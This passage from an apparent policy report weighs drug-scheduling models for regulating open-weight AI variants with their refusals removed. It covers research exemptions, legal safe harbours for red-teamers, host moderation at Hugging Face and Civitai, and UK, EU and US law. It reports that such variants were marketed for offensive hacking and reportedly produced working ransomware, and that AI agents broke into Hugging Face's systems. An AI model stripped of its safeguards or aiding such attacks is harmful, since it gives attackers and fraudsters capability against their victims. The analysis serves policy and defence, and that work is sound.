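The newest arrangement places outside evaluators inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced four agreements of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which each outside organisation works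 within an agreed scope.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI chose these organisations, and no law requires either company to continue the arrangements. The right to publish without a veto is still an improvement on ordinary testing contracts, and experienced evaluators inside a company can investigate questions that outsiders would not know to ask. But they can't easily replace a large number of independent teams. The five agreements cover four organisations, and researchers at other institutions have no way to apply.

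Every company-run route also covers only that company's own models. These routes would not help a researcher studying how well a new variant of GLM-5.3 writes malware, or whether a proposed safeguard for open-weight models survives tampering. If a law removed the public variants without providing another route, it would hinder those studies first.

### Whether restricting variants would repeat the Schedule I mistake

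Opponents of a restriction can point to this drug history. Researchers who now need no permission would have to apply for it. Large companies and famous universities would hire compliance staff, while students, small laboratories and independent researchers would drop out. Officials who approved a dishonest applicant would get the blame for any harm, but few people would notice the studies that slow officials prevented. Delay would also matter more than it does with drugs, because psilocybin is the same molecule after a year and a model variant may no longer be worth studying by then.

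Writing an exemption into the law from the start, the usual answer to these problems, is not enough by itself. Congress included registration for Schedule I research in the original Controlled Substances Act in 1970. The HALT Fentanyl Act later added an exemption that, as written, did not require DEA to act, but scientists still could not use it with confidence.

An exemption needs to work even when the agency is slow. For models, a researcher could file a short notice online and immediately get a numbered receipt, which the law would treat as proof of permission unless the regulator withdrew it. A host could check the number before releasing a file. Similarly, the HALT Fentanyl Act already lets a supplier of a newly scheduled drug treat a copy of the researcher's application as sufficient evidence of authority to receive the drug. Legislators could also delay any restriction until the notice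 system is running, which would give the regulator a reason to finish it on time. DEA had no such reason in 2025, because the fentanyl ban applied whether or not the research rules existed.

Registration should cover an institution and a tier of model variants, rather than one person and one file. Drug researchers often have to amend their registrations when they add a substance, and GAO was told that this was especially hard for people studying substances related to fentanyl because new ones appeared so often. Hundreds of new model variants with refusals removed appear each month, so requiring approval for each file would make it impossible to survey them.

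In some ways, a working exemption is easier to design for AI research than for drug research. Studying a variant on a private computer involves no patients, customs permits or special pharmacies, and a laboratory that cannot obtain a particular variant can often make an equivalent one from the original model. The exemption would mainly have to remove the legal risk.

Security is the exception, because a stolen model file can end up on thousands of computers, while a gram of heroin stolen from a laboratory is still only one gram. Strict storage rules are therefore justified for a developer's helpful-only model, which outsiders do not have, but not for a variant that thousands of people have already downloaded, since another leak would change almost nothing. Drug law sets a researcher's storage rules partly by profession, with a locked cabinet for doctors and stricter rules for everyone else.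 For models, it would make more sense to base the rules on how far the file has already spread.

The objection that restriction would repeat the Schedule I mistake therefore applies more strongly to a broad law that put every refusal-removed variant in the top tier than to a narrow law that covered only the most capable variants and let institutions proceed by notice. Even the narrow law would somewhat burden independent researchers. A university or nonprofit could sponsor them, much as the HALT provision lets registered drug researchers take responsibility for colleagues. But that provision covers only people at the same institution, so a law on models would have to extend the idea to outsiders.

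### Legal safe harbours for outside testers

A safe harbour is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action or other penalties. AI researchers have asked for one because testing a model's safeguards often means breaking the developer's terms of use. A tester who asks a chatbot for bomb instructions to see whether it refuses may look like someone who wants to build one, and the company may close the account or threaten to sue.

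In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who do research in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. The legal commitment is not to sue them for that research, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts for it. A company could let universities or other independent bodies decide who counts as a researcher, so that it could not exclude its critics. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

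The proposal borrows from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws under published rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department also told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. A researcher needs both protections, because neither the company nor the prosecutor is bound by the other's commitment.

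AI researchers also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. The decision left companies to decide when to suspend accounts.

None of these protections would be enough under a law that restricted variants, because they mainly concern models that companies run for their users. Someone with a restricted file on a private computer has no account to lose and may have no contract with the developer. That person would need a defence in the statute itself, which could protect anyone who obtained or made a variant for research, kept it reasonably secure and did not share it with anyone unauthorised to hold it, even if they had forgotten to file a notice. Researchers who collect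 models in bulk would need this defence most, since they may not know which models refuse harmful requests until they have downloaded and tested them.

A malware writer could falsely claim to be a researcher, so a court could ask for evidence from before the investigation began, such as a written plan, test records or a report to the developer. Genuine researchers, including those who work alone, can easily keep such evidence. The defence would not excuse using the model to attack anyone.

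## Controlling supply: registered drug handlers and model-hosting platforms

Legal drugs usually pass from a factory to a distributor, then to a pharmacy or hospital, and finally to a patient. US law requires everyone in this chain except the patient to register with the DEA, so the government can control supply through businesses it already knows. Model files have no such chain, but many people download them from the same few websites, and a law could put duties on those sites.

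### The closed chain for legal drugs

A registered manufacturer may sell a controlled drug only to another registered business, so inspectors can compare the records of both. If a distributor's records show 1,000 bottles sent to a pharmacy that recorded only 900, inspectors know to investigate the sales between the two. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, such as a sudden large order from a small pharmacy. The drug lawfully leaves this chain of registered businesses when a pharmacist fills a registered doctor's prescription.

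DEA can fine a business that breaks these rules or start proceedings to revoke its registration. If the business poses an imminent danger, DEA can suspend the registration before any hearing, as Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026) explains. A pharmacy can't sell controlled drugs without a registration, so the threat of losing it is serious even when nobody faces prison.

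Large quantities of drugs still leaked from the legal chain during the opioid epidemic. Distributors shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people. They reported such sales to a DEA database, but the government did not act on the information in time. Registration and records are of little use unless someone checks them. They also can't control drugs that were never in the legal chain, such as the fentanyl that Mexican traffickers make.

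### Production quotas and shortages

Wosinska and Graham (2026) call production quotas the DEA's most far-reaching control on supply. Among medicines under quota, injectable opioids such as morphine have been in short supply since 2017, and stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) since October 2022.

DEA sets a national ceiling for each drug and divides it among manufacturers. A company needs one kind of quota to make an active ingredient and another to buy it for use in tablets or injections. DEA usually grants these quotas in installments during the year, making about 4,000 decisions annually. Brookings' *Bound by quota* reports that some arrive too late to be useful. DEA also limits how much stock a company may hold, based on the company's recent sales. When contamination closes a factory, a competitor may therefore lack both the quota and the permitted stock to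 replace the lost production.

The national ceiling can also keep a shortage going, because DEA bases it on past sales. Suppose patients need 110 kilograms of a stimulant and the ceiling is 100. Companies can't sell more than 100, so sales don't reflect the other 10 kilograms patients need. If a breakdown then cuts sales to 90, DEA may conclude that patients need less. Wosińska and Graham, in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, add that the shortage of Adderall, a common ADHD drug, spread to two substitutes.

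This explanation fits the stimulants better than the opioids. Injectable products use less than 5% of the quota for the relevant opioids, so the national ceiling leaves plenty of room for them, and the problem is how DEA divides the quota. For both drug classes, quotas mainly prolong shortages that something else may have started.

Brookings argues that quotas are the wrong tool against leakage, which happens mostly in distribution, prescribing and dispensing. A quota limits morphine for cancer patients as well as morphine for dealers. The Justice Department's inspector general made nine recommendations after reviewing the DEA's handling of opioid leakage, and none involved quotas. Patrick Morrisey, then West Virginia's attorney general, had the opposite complaint, calling the quota system a "colossal failure" of drug enforcement, according to the Press Herald. A much lower quota would probably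 have left fewer pills to leak, but it would also have hurt pain patients. VICE's *How the DEA Helped Fuel the Opioid Crisis*, an opinion piece, argues that later cuts pushed some people towards more dangerous street drugs.

Brookings wants Congress to let the FDA set drug quotas and leave registration and enforcement with DEA. Whichever agency sets the quotas, drug controls work better where someone can tell a legitimate buyer from a suspicious one. A pharmacist at least sees a prescription, while the operator of a website that offers a model for download usually has no information about why a visitor wants it.

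### Who supplies model variants

Several kinds of business do part of the work of a drug distributor or pharmacy.

| Drug supplier | Nearest equivalent for models | What the equivalent can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Person who alters or repackages the model | Test it, label it or decide not to publish | May be anonymous and needs no permission |
| Distributor | Host, or a registry that stores software | Refuse, restrict or remove files and record downloads | Cannot recall copies |
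| Pharmacy | Online service that runs the variant for customers | Check customers, block requests and close accounts | Customers may be able to run it themselves |
| Landlord of the premises | Cloud provider that rents out computers | Identify the customer and end the contract | Does not normally inspect what customers run |

Registering the main model hosts would be manageable, but registering everyone who makes a variant would be much harder than registering drug manufacturers. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public host, found that about half of its downloads were of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country.

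Software registries also matter because people need programs to alter and run models. GitHub, one of the largest, bans projects that promote using AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. That list doesn't include removing a text model's refusals. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it, according to its *Synthetic media and AI tools*.

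Cloud providers have the most influence over the largest variants, since few people own the data-centre hardware that a model like GLM-5.3 needs. They know who is paying for the hardware and could close a service that openly sells an unrestricted model to fraudsters. To find a customer who uses such a model privately, they would have to inspect rented machines, which would also expose the confidential data of hospitals and businesses. Requiring providers to act on evidence of misuse would therefore be easier to justify than requiring them to search customers' machines.

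### Hugging Face's rules and tools

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Whether the policy covers a variant with its refusals removed depends mainly on the word "designed". Such a model may write malware on request, but its maker may have designed it only to stop refusing.

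Hugging Face has several ways to respond when it thinks a model is risky. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* listed most of them in 2023, and its policy also allows it to suspend accounts.

| Tool | Effect | Who decides | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Displays a message before the model's page | Usually the uploader | Visitors can click past it |
| Reduced visibility | Keeps the model out of trending lists and feeds | Hugging Face | Direct links still work |
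| Gated access | Makes users request the files and share personal information | Uploader, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | Approval is automatic by default |
| Private setting | Hides the model from the public | Uploader, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | Earlier downloads remain |
| Removal | Ends access through the site | Hugging Face | Earlier downloads remain |
| Account suspension | Stops that account from publishing | Hugging Face | The person may open another |

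Even gated access, which sounds most like a pharmacy, only weakly resembles one. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that everyone who requests access gets it unless the uploader chooses manual approval. Even with manual approval, the model's own publisher checks the applicants. To work as a legal restriction, the gate would need an outside check, such as a research registration number that the host could verify.

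Enforcement relies partly on user reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion on its page. The uploader can respond there, but the discussion can also draw attention to a dangerous file before anyone has decided whether to remove it. A private channel for urgent reports would be safer.

Hugging Face also runs tools people can use in a web browser. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company about research by AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), says that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools readily undressed a woman in a photograph. In a separate review of nearly 500 tools, only 3% showed signs of checking their output.

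The company reportedly replied that it was technically unable to filter requests or results across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried. Outside developers build these tools in different ways, so a single filter for all of them may be difficult to build. But the company could require a working filter before listing an image editor, and it could stop running a tool that failed a test. It has more control over the tools it runs than over a model that someone has already downloaded.

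### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a variant of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar variants still on the platform a month later. The same maker offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A variant from other makers was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and they said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type.

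Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. It may act on how models are marketed, since an openly stated purpose is the easiest evidence that a model was "designed" for hacking, but that doesn't explain why it left the second maker's version up. Nobody reported testing the makers' claims, so the remaining models could be more or less dangerous than the one it removed.

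Hugging Face had been inconsistent before. It removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company took down only some of the models on a list reporters had sent it of models for making sexual images of celebrities without consent. These cases are a small and selective sample, since journalists have little reason to report routine removals, but they suggest that the company often acts on individual complaints without looking for every similar file.

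A rule based on marketing has the same weakness as one based on names, because the maker could delete the word "offensive" and upload the same weights. Under a definition based on descent and behaviour, the maker's wording would count as evidence but wouldn't by itself determine whether the model is restricted.

### Civitai's deletion of 50,000 models

The best evidence on mass removal comes from image models. Civitai is a website where people share these models, including small add-ons that reproduce a particular person's appearance. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) identified 33,804 models of real people, about 15% of the site's add-ons, in data collected up to January 2025.

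Civitai banned AI models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. It gave uploaders a short warning and eventually deleted at least 50,000 of the models. Users had already begun organising an archive. They copied models to Hugging Face in batches, under names such as "Test model", and built a separate index to help others find them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them there, about a tenth of the number deleted.

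Some of the other nine-tenths may have survived the ban, since the reporter counted copies on only one host and people could have kept others on private computers or less visible sites. Archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case a tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of the use. But the copies were harder to find because someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not see them. Casual users therefore probably lost more access than members of the archive group did.

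Hugging Face could have automatically blocked reuploads that were exact copies, whatever their names, by checking them against the fingerprints Civitai had recorded for every file. The archive's index already used those fingerprints to direct people to copies. The archivists had apparently not needed to change the files, though determined users could have done so to evade the check.

Research on later abuse is less encouraging. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a message board where people request fake sexual images. Among the shared models they traced to one archive, the original host had deleted 63.0% at least once, yet people could still download them. This percentage is a share of the models in circulation, so it doesn't measure how many deleted models survive. If hosts had deleted 50,000 models and 630 of those were among 1,000 still circulating, the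 figure would be 63% even though only about 1% of the deleted models remained in use.

Cui and colleagues also found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026, well after Civitai's ban. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, without a model of that person, so the ban left other ways to do the same harm. The study has no count from the same board before May 2025, so it can't show whether the ban reduced the total, and nobody has compared Civitai with a similar site that kept its models.

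The case applies only partly to refusal-removed variants. Someone who wants pictures of a particular person needs a model of that person, a photograph or the skill to build a new model, while someone who wants a text model that answers everything can choose from thousands. Removing 90% of real-person models could make many individuals harder to target, but removing 90% of the variants of one capable text model might leave dozens that work equally well. A ban on those variants would have to be much more complete to have the same effect. Their size would help a ban, however, because volunteers can copy small add-ons in bulk but not models as large as GLM-5.3.

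### Whether hosts should remove these variants

People can support removal without believing it would stop determined criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such people could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, according to a Taiwanese report on the dispute, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

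The Civitai ban is evidence that pressure on a lawful business can quickly remove a great many files, even without a government order. Hugging Face has an office in New York, and the big cloud providers have customers and assets within reach of a court, so courts could enforce a legal ban against them. A ban would have less effect on anonymous sites abroad.

The claim about casual access is plausible too, but how much removing models would help depends on who causes the harm. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, a few active producers made images for many people who only requested them, and the busiest producer made 780. Taking models away from the requesters would change little if those producers kept their copies. Hackers who sell attacks as a service could also keep their copies and continue serving customers. Removal would help more against fraud and harassment by people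 who work alone and don't know where else to find a model.

Removing a model from hosting platforms is useful even if copies survive, because a file that takes an evening to find will have fewer users than one on the first page of search results. Registering pharmacies is likewise useful even though some drugs leak from them. Strong evidence supports opponents' point that copies survive, but this is a much better argument against expensive or intrusive enforcement than against removal. Pursuing every private copy would cost far more than removing public ones and would probably achieve little extra.

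Removal might also send people to less careful sites. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face in November. Five carried malicious software, and two of those were advertised as "uncensored". People downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on another registry. Even users of the main host therefore risk downloading malicious software, but the scan shows that researchers can check the whole site for a known kind of malicious file. Nobody is likely to do that for scattered private archives.

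The other main objection is that restriction would leave only governments and large companies with unrestricted models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi) accepts that open models can reduce concentration of power but notes that some of their defenders also profit from them. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the many organisations that run such models and has announced that it is buying Hugging Face. These financial interests are a reason to examine the companies' evidence closely, but they don't make the concern about power wrong.

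When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, uses the episode to argue that security teams should keep an open model ready on their own computers. A small company under attack can't wait weeks for a developer to approve its access. This supports open-weight models in general, but it doesn't show that the team needed one with its refusals removed, or that everyone else should be able to download such a variant.

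The two objections also weaken each other. If removed variants are cheap to rebuild, a ban on hosting them can't give powerful institutions a monopoly. People without the skill to rebuild them would lose most, including small charities, local journalists and petty criminals. The worry about power applies more to a ban on possession, or on the original open-weight models, than to removal by hosts.

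Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn and wanted a middle course that would let users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. That could satisfy a novelist or programmer annoyed by needless refusals, but not a researcher who needs to see what the model does without safeguards.

The evidence best supports hosts removing or properly gating variants of the few most capable releases and leaving variants of weak ones alone. The main hosts could share fingerprints of restricted files. They should also give uploaders a reason for each removal and a chance to appeal, which would make it harder for hosts to remove one model while leaving an equivalent one up.

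## Laws that already restrict AI models, and limits on such laws

Hosts can remove a model under their own rules, but a government that wants to restrict one needs a law. Britain, the European Union and Australia have rules that apply to certain AI models or tools themselves, not only to how people use them. None of these rules specifically targets models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Most concern sexual images, but they show how legislators have defined a forbidden model and what the law requires of people who make, hold or host one.

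### Britain's two offences

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes programs and electronic information, so a file of model weights counts. The maximum sentence is five years.

Whether the offence covers a model depends on what someone made or adapted it for. It does not cover an ordinary image model that an offender misuses, and the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence is aimed at people who train existing models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, found one webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses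 of 128 named victims. The purpose of those models was clear, but purpose would be harder to prove against someone who removed every safeguard from an image model and claimed to want only legal nudity.

People who possess such a model have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what it was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for long. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it finds out. A separate power in the Act lets ministers permit organisations to hold these models for testing.

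The offence had not come into force by late August 2026, and ministers will set the start date under Section 255. Part 5 of the Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, which their own governments will bring into force. The Scottish offence is slightly narrower because it does not cover drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

Section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. Making, adapting or supplying such a tool carries up to three years in prison, but the section doesn't punish possession. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating such images. A disclaimer on the label, the trick used by sellers of "bath salts", therefore doesn't settle the matter.

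Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people making such images without consent. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can do this with filters. This is harder for someone who publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can switch the filters off. Courts will have to decide what steps are reasonable in that case. The police did not receive guidance on the offence, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until October.

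Hosts get the same protection as under Section 72 if they act promptly once they know. A host that removed only some of the models reported to it, as Hugging Face has done, would lose its protection for the rest. Both offences also apply to British nationals and companies abroad, but a foreign uploader working outside Britain would be very hard to prosecute.

### The EU's ban and Australia's duties on hosts

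In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to forbid nudification apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The bans applied only from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

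The bans are in Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules but not from this list. Article 5 forbids AI systems, and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A nudification website is clearly a system, but a file of weights without an interface is usually only a model, so the bans may not cover it until someone builds it into a working tool.

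Australia places duties on services that host AI models. The eSafety Commissioner, its online safety regulator, issued the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Industry Standard 2024*. The standard covers the most serious illegal material, including child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. One category of service it covers is the "model distribution platform", which the eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines as a service that makes models available and lets users upload them.

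Hugging Face fits that definition, but a developer who offers only its own models from its own website does not. The eSafety Commissioner's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) explains that, after a consultation, the regulator limited the category to hosts of other people's models. The maker of a refusal-removed variant could therefore stay outside the category by offering it the same way. A separate category covers services that generate images or other material without enough controls against pornographic or banned output. A service leaves that category if its controls make such output unlikely, which is close to judging the service by its measured behaviour.

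In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator intervened, so that uploaders must try to prevent their models from being used for child abuse or pro-terror material. The regulator's later *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) gives hosts separate duties on pornography and other adult material. The rules have not removed the problem. The regulator's public guide, *Hugging Face*, warns of reports that users have uploaded models that can make non-consensual material.

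Suppose someone removes the refusals from a capable text model and promotes it for hacking. The table shows how each rule would apply.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Would it cover the hacking model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Section 72 | Someone made or adapted the model to create child sexual abuse images | No |
| UK, Section 99 | A reasonable person would think it was made or supplied for fake intimate images | No |
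| EU bans | The system is a nudification tool or generates child sexual abuse material | No |
| Australian standard | The host accepts models from users | Only indirectly, if it also produces illegal material such as pro-terror content |

These rules all start from a particular kind of harmful output. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to create those images, so legislators could ban the tools without defining accepted uses beyond testing and police work. A hacking model has lawful users, so a law restricting it would have to define which uses are accepted.

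### Two rules that miss refusal-removed variants

The EU's AI Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them and, for the most powerful models, assessing serious risks. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

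Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone who retrained all its weights would cross the threshold after about 5 trillion. Someone who removed its refusals by training on 10 million tokens, an invented but generous figure, would use 1/500,000 of the compute needed to cross it.

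The threshold suits its purpose, which is to spare a company that adapts a model for customer service from the original developer's paperwork. But it is a poor measure of danger, because the original model already has the dangerous abilities. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because it would cover thousands of harmless adaptations before it reached the ways of removing refusals that use the least compute.

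The US rule, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models no more powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption would have widened each time someone released a more powerful open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced it was rescinding the rule.

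Even if the rule had survived, it would not have covered a variant of an open-weight model, however dangerous. It could have covered a developer's helpful-only model if someone sent the weights abroad. Export controls make sense in that case, because restricting a file is most effective while few people have it.

### Where US policy stands

The main official advice on open weights comes from a 2024 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with preset thresholds, and act when a threshold was crossed. One possible action was to require hosts to keep restricted weights off their platforms or offer them only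 in select cases.

NTIA wanted the government to judge open weights by their marginal risk, which is the same idea as subtracting a baseline when measuring misuse potential. It also warned against defining dangerous models by size. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, so a size threshold set between them would have covered only the weaker model.

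NTIA also advised tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. It thought restrictions would work best within that period, before the ability reached the public. For hacking, the gap is about four months, by CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3. An order like DEA's on the kratom compounds, which took less than eight weeks, would fit within that time, but a full drug evaluation and hearing would not. A regulator would therefore have to settle its tests and tiers in advance.

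Some of the evidence NTIA lacked now exists, particularly on hacking. But new test results don't resolve NTIA's other concern, that the government did not have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

In late April 2026, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated refusal-removed models to House members, WYSU reports. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that people could use the software to "build weapons of mass destruction" and described it as available on "kind of the black market", though people download these models from ordinary, lawful websites. Such a demonstration is better evidence that the models will comply with harmful requests than that they can give effective help. No federal bill naming refusal-removed models appears to have followed.

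The White House has focused on the companies that build the strongest models. An executive order in 2026 set up an officially voluntary evaluation of frontier models, and its text states that it does not set up licensing of releases. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards. Such pressure works on a company with a known address and paying customers, but it would do little about someone who uploads a model anonymously.

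### Whether weights are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code, the instructions programmers write, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because nobody learns a maker's ideas by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model.

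Opponents of restriction can argue instead that a language model produces text, and that Americans are free to read most text, including text about explosives. The developer of one refusal-removal program made a related point to National Public Radio, comparing AI to a search engine. A law that restricted a model for producing text about forbidden subjects would look like a restriction on speech about those subjects, and courts strike down most laws that restrict speech by subject.

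A legislator could answer that the law targets what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order that stopped a magazine's website from posting it, because anyone could use it to copy films with little effort. A schedule based on whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack would have a fair chance of similar treatment. The government would then have to show that the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

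By that standard, restricting a few highly capable hacking variants is much easier to defend than restricting every model that will write a sex scene. But the comparison with a DVD program is imperfect, because that program did one thing and a language model also writes essays and poems. No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that even a chatbot's output is speech.

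British and EU legislators have more freedom here, since European human rights law allows proportionate limits on expression to prevent crime.

### Permission before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance instead of punishing it later. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. A panel of appeals judges ruled for Bernstein in 1999, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not properly review a refusal. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. The decision is therefore not binding, but it is still a useful guide to what a licensing system should avoid.

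A law requiring everyone to get approval before uploading a model would repeat those faults on a far larger scale. Legislators could instead let people upload models without approval and allow the regulator to restrict particular families of variants afterwards, with written reasons, a short deadline and quick court review. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because listing a variant also bars others from posting it later.

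Judges have occasionally allowed prior restraint when the danger seemed extreme. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court might likewise accept an order against a uniquely dangerous AI model, then see little point in the order once thousands of people had copies. Emergency listing like that used for drugs would be the hardest part of a scheduling system for AI to defend, because courts cannot review the DEA's temporary orders in the ordinary way.

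### Clear rules and delegated power

A criminal law must also give people fair warning of what it forbids. Chemists cannot agree on when two molecules are "substantially similar", and a ban on models with "inadequate safeguards" would cause similar disputes. A numerical threshold is clearer because uploaders can test a model against it before sharing the model.

If the regulator publishes every test question, makers can train a variant to refuse only those questions, but if it keeps the whole test secret, nobody can check a model beforehand. It could instead publish the method, the threshold and a practice set, keep the real questions private, and penalise only people who continue to share a variant after a warning. Warnings would be easy to send, since most uploaders can be reached through the host.

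A statute that let an agency restrict AI models would probably survive the objection that Congress, not an agency, must decide what is a crime, if it defined misuse potential, required findings and capped the penalties. In 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to schedule drugs temporarily, because Congress had set criteria that meaningfully limited that power. In 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies, the Court kept its lenient general test for delegating power to agencies.

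Stretching an old law to cover AI models would be riskier. NTIA suggested that restrictions might rest on existing export law, but did not examine the question in detail. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has expressly required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. A broad ban on publishing open-weight models could well count as such a decision. Now that *Chevron* deference is gone, Congress would also have to define the statute's main terms itself or leave that to the courts.

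### Political interference

Officials with power over models could use it against companies they dislike or models whose answers offend them. The Cato Institute sees the Fable episode as a warning. It says the government gave no public standard for what made the model dangerous and relied on verbal evidence, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. That account supports the complaint about secrecy better than the charge of retaliation, because officials may have had a security reason they did not publish.

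Cato, which wants Congress to write the rules, opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal process worse in some ways. Under a formal regime, the government would at least have to give technical reasons, follow known procedures and answer to Congress. A similar argument favours a schedule over improvised orders, and it matters even more for individuals. A student whose model the government restricted could not arrange private talks with the White House but could file an appeal.

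Formal procedures did not keep politics out of drug scheduling. British ministers, for example, overruled their advisers on cannabis. Making technical findings binding and giving listings expiry dates would help limit political influence over AI model restrictions, and the law should also forbid the regulator to consider the political opinions in a model's output. A hostile government could still appoint compliant testers, but anyone with the weights could repeat the tests and publish different results, provided the law protected their right to do so.

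## A tiered scheme applied to five kinds of variant

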